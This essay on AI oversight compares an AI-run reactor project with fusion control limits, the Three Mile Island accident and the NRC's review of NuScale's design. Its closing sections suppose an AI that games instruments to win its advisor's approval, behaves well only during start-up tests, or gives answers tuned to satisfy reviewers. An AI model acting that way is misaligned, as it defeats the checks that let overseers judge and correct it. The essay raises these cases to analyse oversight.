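Fixed limits prevent extreme commands to a tokamak, but a series of permitted commands may still cause a disruption. Degrave and colleagues therefore recommend a backup or an interlock for machines that can't withstand one.

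This approach also leaves room for new ideas. GPT-5 tried mixtures that nobody had tested, and the TCV network held two plasmas at once, whereas the pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents avoid anything unprecedented. The limits on GPT-5 and the TCV network only had to ensure that a failed idea did little harm, so neither system had to copy anyone.

Operators of both kinds of equipment can also start again after a failure. The laboratory discards a failed plate, and fusion researchers can prepare another run if the machine is undamaged. Engineers can therefore improve the limits after a mistake, as Smith and colleagues did after the buffer error.

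People still had to understand the equipment well enough to set its limits, but they didn't have to predict what the AI would do with it. Ginkgo's staff knew which ingredients and volumes their robots could handle, and DIII-D's engineers knew how much power its equipment could take.

### Why a construction project is harder to limit

A reactor's advisor could try to do the same by setting a minimum flow for the cooling water. If the water may warm by up to 30 degrees as it passes through, a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat at full power needs about 8,000 litres a second. Immediately after shutdown, when it still produces 70 megawatts, it needs about 560 litres a second, and a day later about 80.

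No single minimum flow works for the whole project. A minimum of 560 litres a second could let the core overheat at full power, while a minimum of 8,000 would prevent the AI from stopping the pumps for maintenance even before the fuel arrives. A useful limit has to depend on whether the reactor contains fuel, how much power it is producing and how long ago it shut down. A reactor engineer could write that rule, but Taylor's advisor wouldn't know to account for decay heat.

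A construction project also keeps adding equipment that needs new limits. DIII-D has a known set of heating beams, valves and coils, and engineers add new devices deliberately. A building site with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components that might affect each other, and the next component adds 1,000 more. Most of these pairs won't matter, but someone has to know which ones do, and if the AI is designing a new type of reactor, perhaps nobody knows yet.

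PACMAN's rule for conflicting commands is a sensible limit that can be dangerous in other settings. Suppose one controller wants to start a reactor's backup pump, and another wants to keep it off for an inspection. If neither command takes effect, the pump stays off. This is safe on an empty building site but dangerous if the main pump has just failed and the core is hot.

Mistakes in the limits are also harder to correct in a construction project. In the laboratory, the checks let through two known flawed plates out of 480. If a construction project had 480 steps and its checks missed flaws at the same rate, the chance of at least one flawed step would be about 87 percent. Many of these flaws would be harmless or repairable, but builders couldn't deal with a melted core by discarding it and adding a rule for the next one.

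The advisor could limit the AI to a short list of well-understood actions, such as digging foundations and laying ordinary pipes, and require it to ask before doing anything else. This would be safe for much of the building work, but to finish the reactor the AI would eventually have to ask for permission to load the fuel, just as GPT-5 asked for ingredients that were not on its list. Ginkgo's staff could add an ingredient and check the result on the next plate, but the advisor would have to decide whether to allow the fuel before seeing how the reactor behaved with it.

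## Three Mile Island: operators who could not tell what the reactor was doing

People who understand reactors can also misjudge one when they take over from its automatic systems. On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted while licensed operators were at the controls. An automatic safety system had started pumping in water that would have saved the core, but the operators reduced the flow.

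President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979, and most of the times and quantities below come from its chronology. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the regulator's shorter account.

### The first two minutes

The reactor heated water in a closed loop of pipes called the primary system. Four pumps drove this water through the core and then through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. The plant held the primary water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water, and a relief valve on top of the tank could let steam out.

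Shortly after 4 a.m., a mechanical or electrical failure stopped the main feedwater pumps. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. Less heat was leaving the primary system, so its pressure rose, and the relief valve opened about a second later. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down. It had been running at 97 percent of full power, or about 2,700 megawatts of heat, and it kept producing decay heat.

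After 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the control system to cut the power that held the relief valve open. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and steam continued to escape.

When a light on the control panel went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light only showed whether the valve was receiving power, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve had closed. A written plan can mislead an advisor in the same way if they treat a record of what the AI ordered as a record of what happened.

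Emergency feedwater pumps had started by then, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. An operator discovered this after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay did little to harm the core but distracted the operators. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered emergency injection. Two pumps began forcing roughly 3,800 litres of water a minute into the primary system. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor.

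### Why the operators cut the cooling

About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned off one of the injection pumps and reduced the other to less than 380 litres a minute because the water level in the pressurizer was rising fast.

No instrument showed the water level around the core. The NRC explains that the designers saw no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the pressurizer's water level instead, assuming that if it was high enough, the core was covered. They had also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Water hardly compresses, so without the pressurizer's cushion of steam, a small disturbance could cause a damaging surge in pressure. The operators therefore believed that the plant had plenty of water and that the injection pumps were about to overfill it.

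The water level in the pressurizer was rising because the plant was losing water. The open valve at the top of the pressurizer drew water up into the tank. The falling pressure also let water boil elsewhere in the primary system, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The gauge measured the pressurizer level correctly, but the operators could no longer learn anything about the core from it.

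The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve, but they left it open for more than two hours. There were clues that steam was escaping. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but that valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping steam were on the back of the control panel, where the operators could not see them from their normal positions.

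After about an hour, the four main coolant pumps began to vibrate because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators turned off two pumps 73 minutes into the accident and the other two at about 100 minutes. Severe vibration can wreck a pump and break its seals, which would have caused another leak, so turning the pumps off was a sensible precaution in a plant whose core was under water. But the moving mixture had been cooling the core. Once it stopped moving, the steam and water separated, and the water level dropped below the top of the fuel.

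By then, about 121,000 litres had escaped, more than a third of the water in the primary system. Some of it had left through a drain line the operators were using to lower the pressurizer level. The system lost an average of 20 litres a second, while the reduced injection supplied at most about 6 litres a second.

A rough calculation shows why the core then overheated. Turning a litre of cold water into steam absorbs about 2.6 megajoules, so injecting 6 litres a second could remove about 16 megawatts of heat. The core was still producing between 1 and 2 percent of its earlier power, or 27 to 54 megawatts. The steam generators had removed much of this heat while the coolant pumps ran, but they could remove little after the pumps stopped. Full injection, at about 63 litres a second, could have removed around 160 megawatts.

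The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., after a supervisor who had just arrived suggested it. They did not get a main coolant pump running steadily again until that evening, and by then about half the core had melted.

People near the plant were almost unharmed. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The reactor never ran again. Workers removed its fuel between 1985 and 1990, and decommissioning continues today.

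Cutting the injection was a trap action in Kosoy's sense, at least for the plant, though it was usually the correct response to a rising water level in the pressurizer. A careful advisor who understands reactors can therefore still violate the sanity condition by mistaking one state for another. If a DRL agent had delegated this step to the operators, it would have discarded the true hypothesis, as in the coolant pump example.

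### What the investigators blamed

The NRC attributes the accident to equipment malfunctions, design problems and workers' errors. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but it asked why they acted as they did. It criticised training that prepared operators much better for normal operation than for serious accidents, confusing procedures, and a control room that made important information hard to find.

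It also found that others had already known about the danger. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators cut the emergency injection. But the reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and he asked for clearer instructions to operators. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when its relief valve stuck open 13 months later.

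The operators therefore lacked one piece of advice, which was to keep the injection on even if the pressurizer appeared full, unless other readings showed that the core had enough cooling. They could have followed it without knowing why the level was rising.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were organised by event, with one for a leak, another for a loss of feedwater, and so on. As Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to take. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they called for was out of order. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the valve was closed, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for a leak.

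The procedures that replaced these start from symptoms. Operators check a short list of functions that keep the plant safe in any accident, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping enough water in the primary system. If a reading shows that one is failing, they follow steps to restore it, whatever the cause.

One useful symptom is how far the primary water is below its boiling point, which depends on the pressure. At 150 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 342 °C, so water at 300 °C has a margin of about 42 degrees. At 70 times atmospheric pressure, it boils at about 286 °C, so water at 300 °C would already have started to boil as the pressure fell. An operator who sees that the margin is gone keeps the injection running, even if the pressurizer level is high, and doesn't need to know whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has broken.

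Introducing these procedures took years. In October 1980, the NRC collected the requirements it had approved since the accident in NUREG-0737. Eisenhut, in *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, gave licensees further instructions on upgrading their emergency procedures, reviewing their control room designs and installing displays of the most important safety readings. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, this supplement appeared in December 1982 and required every plant to submit a package for upgrading its procedures. The agency audited the results at only a selection of plants, starting in 1984, five years after the accident.

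Symptoms can mislead operators too. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concludes that the approach could in theory produce effective guidelines, but warns that different accidents may share symptoms. For example, the pressure and the pressurizer level can both fall because the primary system is leaking or because a broken steam pipe is cooling it too quickly. A leak calls for continued injection. After rapid cooling, too much injection can raise the pressure while the reactor vessel is cold and more likely to crack. The procedure therefore needs further checks to distinguish the two cases.

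The NRC lists many other changes, including better operator training, emergency drills several times a year and at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Plants also began to collect and share operating experience, which addressed the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. The NRC says these changes significantly improved safety, though it is partly judging its own work. A later NRC review of the decade after the accident also reports substantial changes, but lists some of the work as unfinished.

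A symptom-based procedure could help Taylor's advisor more than a long explanation of reactor physics. A layperson can follow a rule such as "If the margin to boiling is gone, keep the pumps on." But somebody who understands the reactor has to choose the symptoms and test the rules. If the AI wrote them, the advisor would still have to trust that it had left out nothing important.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

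Better procedures don't solve a more general problem with handing control to people in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. The operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but automation removes the easy work that gave them practice for the difficult parts.

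An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target. Physical control skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner. But when the expert has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

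Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the injection less than five minutes after the first pump stopped, while alarms were sounding and the plant was behaving in a way they had not been trained to expect.

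Watching the automatic system is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to judge which of a computer's decisions to accept if designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do.

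One of Bainbridge's suggestions resembles plan-level transparency. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also recommends regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that is impossible. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she argues that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every situation either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in the situations the instructions don't cover.

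She gives a stricter rule for processes that can fail within seconds, and names pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, as an example. Such processes need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argues that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, some of which show benefits from automation. In one, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when an autopilot was flying, perhaps because it gave them time to think. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. Bainbridge accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. So it seems better to ask an advisor to judge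 a plan months before construction than to take control of a running reactor.

Her argument applies to DRL, which counts a falling number of delegations as a success. If delegations grew only as fast as Kosoy's bound, a horizon ten thousand times longer would make the average gap between them a thousand times longer. An AI that had consulted its advisor once an hour would then do so about once every six weeks. Those requests would often concern cases in which the AI's hypotheses disagreed about a catastrophe. The theorem still holds because it assumes that the advisor's skill never declines.

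### How far the comparison with an AI's advisor goes

The operators at Three Mile Island were in a better position than Taylor's advisor in most respects. They had trained on reactors and worked at this one every day. The plant's equipment followed known rules, and people had reviewed its design before construction. The operators still misread the plant within minutes of its automatic shutdown. This is strong evidence that general competence doesn't make someone a safe advisor when a system is in an unfamiliar state. But a single accident can't show how often such mistakes happen, and other operators have handled many automatic shutdowns without damage.

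The comparison is weaker for deception. The plant had no aims, and its panel light misled the operators because of a poor design choice. Engineers could correct the problem by measuring the valve's position directly and adding other instruments. An AI that earns more reward when its advisor approves might look for a way around such instruments, as in the SmartVault example.

The operators could not ask their control panel why the pressurizer was filling while the pressure fell. An honest AI could answer that question, point out the stuck valve and keep the injection running until the advisor understood.

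The greatest difference is that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood how the reactor worked. They had warned of the operators' mistake a year before it happened. After the accident, specialists could reconstruct what had happened, write better procedures and teach them to operators at other plants. If an AI designs a new type of reactor that no person understands, there may be no engineer who can write such a warning, and no one who can check the AI's emergency procedures before the advisor needs them.

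## How regulators approve a reactor that no single person can check

No single engineer fully understands a conventional nuclear power plant either. In the United States, a company that wants to build one must first explain the whole plant in writing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the review among many specialists. This is plan-level transparency carried out by an institution. The NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor design is well documented and shows how much work this process takes and what it can miss.

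### From a written plan to full power

A developer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, a process with six stages. Anyone who later applies for a licence to build and run that design at a particular site can rely on the certification.

1. The developer submits an application. Its main part is a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and predicts how it would behave in normal operation and in accidents.
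2. NRC specialists review the report. They send the developer written questions, audit its calculations and test results, and repeat some of the important calculations themselves.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts independent of the NRC's staff, reviews the design and the staff's conclusions.
4. During construction, the owner carries out inspections, tests and analyses. The results must meet acceptance criteria that the licence fixed in advance, and the NRC makes its own checks.
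5. The owner may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion.
6. The owner starts the reactor and raises its power in steps, with tests at each level.

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to reach fuel loading under this licensing process, the NRC (2022) announced in August 2022. It had to meet 398 acceptance criteria, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. The licence had fixed these criteria before construction, so nobody could quietly relax them to suit what the builders produced.

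The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* sets out the order of the last stage: tests before fuel loading, fuel loading, the first chain reaction, low power and then rising power. At each power level, the owner extrapolates the test results, compares them with the predictions and decides whether it is prudent to continue. NRC inspectors confirm that the owner has done this.

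Raising a reactor's power slowly limits the damage from a mistake. A reactor that produces 160 megawatts of heat at full power gives off about 11 megawatts of decay heat just after it shuts down from that level. If it shuts down after a long test at 5 percent power, it gives off only about 0.6 megawatts.

### Two million pages

NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016. According to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*, the application ran to 12,000 pages, and NuScale made more than 2 million further pages available for audits. Reading the audit pages full-time, at two minutes each, would take one person about 33 years.

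In a letter to the NRC, *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021), NuScale vice president Thomas Bergman wrote that the review took more than 250,000 hours. That is about 125 years of full-time work for one person. The NRC's staff finished in 41 months, and the ACRS held about 40 meetings.

The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives a range of 108,000 to 257,104 staff hours for six design certifications, so NuScale's review was near the top of that range. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, 250,000 hours would cost about $79 million. Most of the money went into preparing the application. NuScale said preparation took more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work, while Bergman said preparation and review together cost at least $500 million.

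The review took a long time partly because NuScale had not finished the design. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) lists 29 especially difficult issues, some due to missing information. For example, NuScale was still testing its emergency cooling valves during the review. It changed the valves because of the results, and the staff then had to review them again.

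The NRC staff issued their final safety evaluation in August 2020, and the agency certified the design in January 2023 with its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023).

### Emergency cooling that could restart the reactor

NuScale's reactor circulates its coolant without pumps. Hot water rises through the core and a chimney above it (the riser), then cools and sinks through the surrounding space (the downcomer). A steel containment vessel encloses the reactor and stands mostly underwater in a large pool. In an emergency, five valves open, even without electric power. Steam escapes into the containment vessel, condenses on its cold wall and flows back to the core as water. This design would suit Taylor's advisor much better than a reactor that melts if someone turns off its pumps.

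But the cooling water also contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps suppress the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with almost none. This diluted water collects in the downcomer. If something pushed it into the core, the chain reaction could restart quickly enough to damage the fuel.

After the ACRS raised this danger in early 2020, NuScale added holes to the riser so that the water would mix, and changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) accepts that these changes work until the emergency valves open. After that, the water level falls below the holes, and in some accidents the downcomer could lose too much boron within a few hours. Operators who then added water to return the plant to normal might push the diluted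 water into the core and cause harm, even though more water would have saved the core at Three Mile Island. They would have no way to measure where the boron was.

Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, refused to endorse the staff's approval. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, traced the problem to the list of physical effects that NuScale drew up early in the design. The list omitted boron dilution, so the later accident analyses and risk estimates omitted it too. In his preliminary calculations, spraying cold water into the pressurizer could fill the whole core with diluted water in less than a minute.

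Lu estimated how often this might damage the core by multiplying three numbers:

- Emergency cooling starts at least once in a thousand years of operation.
- The water contains enough boron for dilution to be dangerous during about a third of each fuel cycle.
- Operators add water at the wrong time in between one in a hundred and one in a thousand cases.

The product is between 0.3 and 3 core-damaging accidents per million years. Lu's own range extends to 33, ten times higher than these numbers support. That figure would be right if emergency cooling started once a century.

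Lu's supervisor rejected the dissent in the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*. The supervisor agreed that NuScale had identified the problem late, but argued that operators would have to take several deliberate steps to add the water, against procedures that would warn them not to. A separate NRC calculation had found that the most severe case required a small leak, control rods that failed to enter the core, emergency valves that failed to open and then a serious operator error. The supervisor considered this combination extremely unlikely. But nobody had written the procedures yet, because the NRC leaves them to a later stage of licensing.

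The ACRS took a position between the two. It recommended certification but asked to see a workable recovery strategy, and it disagreed with the staff's view that the risk assessment needed no update.

NuScale dealt with the problem in its next design, the US460, which has a system that adds boron without pumps or operators, as Lu had suggested. Baskets in the containment vessel hold boron that dissolves into the water flowing back to the core. The riser also has holes at several heights. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) concludes that these changes resolve the committee's concern. The calculated margin against a restart was still small, so the committee asked NuScale to work out how much extra safety its cautious assumptions provided.

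Years before anyone could have loaded fuel, the process found a danger the designers had missed. But the NRC certified the first design without a proven way to recover from the accident.

### Who looks at the whole plant?

The NRC's staff review an application chapter by chapter. The NRC's *Reactor*, for example, is Chapter 4 of the staff's evaluation and covers Chapter 4 of NuScale's safety report. This lets each specialist judge a part of the plan that they understand, without anyone having to understand all of it.

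The boron problem involved emergency cooling, accident analysis, operators' actions and risk assessment, each covered in a different chapter. Emergency cooling looked adequate because there was plenty of water to cover the core. The accident analysis left out the systems that operators might use to add water, because the plant didn't depend on them for safety. Both judgements seemed reasonable until somebody asked how the added water would affect the boron.

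The NRC later acknowledged that its reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole design. It gave the chapter on electric power as an example. NuScale's reactor is supposed to be safe without electric power, so reviewers could not judge that chapter until others had confirmed that the cooling and control systems would work in a power failure.

Several safeguards are meant to catch problems that fall between chapters. A probabilistic risk assessment combines equipment failures and human errors into sequences and estimates how often each would damage the core. It can cover the whole plant, but it includes only the effects that analysts have thought of. NuScale's first version left out boron dilution. NRC staff can expose a wrong assumption by doing their own calculations. They can also put a disagreement on record, as Lu did, and a supervisor must answer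 it.

For NuScale, the ACRS also organised part of its review by problem, choosing five topics that cut across the chapters: the emergency cooling valves, the steam generators, boron dilution, radioactive releases and the risk assessment. The NRC has since recommended that a small team from different fields review each new design as a whole, starting before the developer applies.

The staff excluded three parts of the design from final approval: a shield wall, a system for monitoring gas after an accident, and the steam generator tubes, which unstable water flow might damage. A future applicant would have to settle these. Some ACRS members thought NuScale should have finished its work on the steam generators before certification, and the committee noted that some uncertainty would remain until somebody built and operated a module.

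### Too slow or too lenient?

Bergman called the review a success but argued that much of the effort had little to do with safety. He wrote that NuScale had to analyse accidents far less likely than one in a million per year, and often gave in to the staff because arguing would have delayed the project. He wanted a neutral person to settle such disputes and a narrower role for the ACRS. The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, pointed out that NuScale's reactor was a smaller version of a type the NRC had regulated for decades. Its *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* argues that if such a reactor was so hard to license, the process would suit really new designs even less.

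The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to aim for reviews that take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. At $317 an hour, $10 million would pay for about 31,500 hours, an eighth of what NuScale's review took.

Others thought the NRC had left too much unresolved. In *Questions for NuScale VOYGR Reactor Certification*, written for the Environmental Working Group, Makhijani and Ramana (2023) argued that open safety questions would probably further delay NuScale's newer design.

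In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that would require the NRC to review new reactor applications within 18 months, Utility Dive reported. Another order would give the Departments of Energy and Defense a larger part in licensing. That same month, the NRC approved NuScale's US460 design after just under two years (Camacho, 2025, *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*). The approval came two months ahead of schedule, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460* project page.

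The second review could go faster because the staff and the ACRS concentrated on what had changed since the first design. The ACRS needed 70 percent fewer meetings. This is good evidence that experience speeds up a review, but not that 18 months is enough for an unfamiliar reactor. The NRC accepted NuScale's first application in March 2017, so an 18-month limit would have ended that review in September 2018. The ACRS raised its concern about diluted water in the downcomer almost a year and a half after that. With a tighter schedule and a more complete application, the committee might have found the problem sooner, but it might also have missed it.

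The NRC has also cut the hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants from $318 to $148 and limited ACRS reviews to "novel and noteworthy issues", according to its *Licensing Efficiencies* page. The narrower reviews save time if somebody can tell in advance which issues are novel. Boron in cooling water was familiar, but the danger came from combining it with a new cooling system. The NRC lost 290 employees in fiscal year 2025 and hired 117, a net loss of about 6 percent of its staff.

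AI has begun to do some of the reading. The NRC is testing a generative AI tool in its review of a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look up precedents and compare documents. These are modest tasks, and people can check the results against the original documents.

An AI could eventually help with divided review by reading every chapter and looking for conflicts between them. But it would also have to notice what no chapter mentions. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the errors that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

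### What an AI's plan would lack

Suppose an AI designs a new type of reactor for Taylor's advisor, who sends the plan to a regulator. The advisor would no longer have to judge the engineering alone, and some of the regulator's methods would work as well as they do for NuScale.

Inspections and start-up tests are the best example, because they check whether the reactor matches the plan without relying on the plan's author. If the AI promised two sets of cooling pumps and installed only one, an inspector would notice. If the core behaved differently from the prediction at low power, the owner could stop before raising the power further. The tests are less useful if the AI also runs the plant, because it might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. They also can't cover every accident, because some are too dangerous to stage, such as pushing diluted water into a working core.

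The regulator would have more trouble finding out whether the plan was complete. NuScale's engineers had strong reasons to look for dangers and still left one out. Reviewers found it because they knew, partly from other reactors, how boron behaves in boiling water. NuScale's fuel is a shortened version of ordinary commercial fuel and works under milder conditions than the fuel in existing plants. Even one earlier plant can help. When the NRC (2023) authorised fuel loading at Vogtle Unit 4, it said its work had benefited from licensing Unit 3. A regulator reviewing the AI's reactor would have no earlier plants of its kind to learn from.

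The measurements needed to review an AI-designed reactor might not exist. Lu and his supervisor disagreed about how much boron escapes with the steam in NuScale's reactor. NuScale had used a German formula based on tests under different conditions, and Lu cited other measurements that were about twice as high. His supervisor replied that those measurements did not apply to NuScale's reactor. They could argue about this because several laboratories had boiled water containing boron and published the results. If the AI chose a coolant that nobody had studied, reviewers might have only its own simulation, with no independent evidence to check it against.

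The plan would also lack an author who could be held responsible in the usual way. NuScale had to answer the staff's questions, usually within 60 days, and open its calculations to audits. After the boron problem came to light, NuScale investigated why its engineers had missed it. A company that submitted an AI's design could take legal responsibility for it, but its engineers might be unable to explain the design. The AI could answer questions, probably within seconds, but if it had learned to give answers that satisfy reviewers, like the human simulator in the vault example, more answers would not make the plan easier to judge.

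An AI could also work too fast for the reviewers. NuScale took years to write its 2 million pages, which gave the reviewers some chance of keeping up. An AI might write as many in a few days and redesign the plant after every question, and each new version would need another review.

A regulator can refuse to go faster than the evidence allows. US rules already require developers to demonstrate how each safety feature performs and show that the features work together acceptably. For an unfamiliar reactor, that could mean years of laboratory experiments and perhaps a small prototype, however quickly the AI finished the design.
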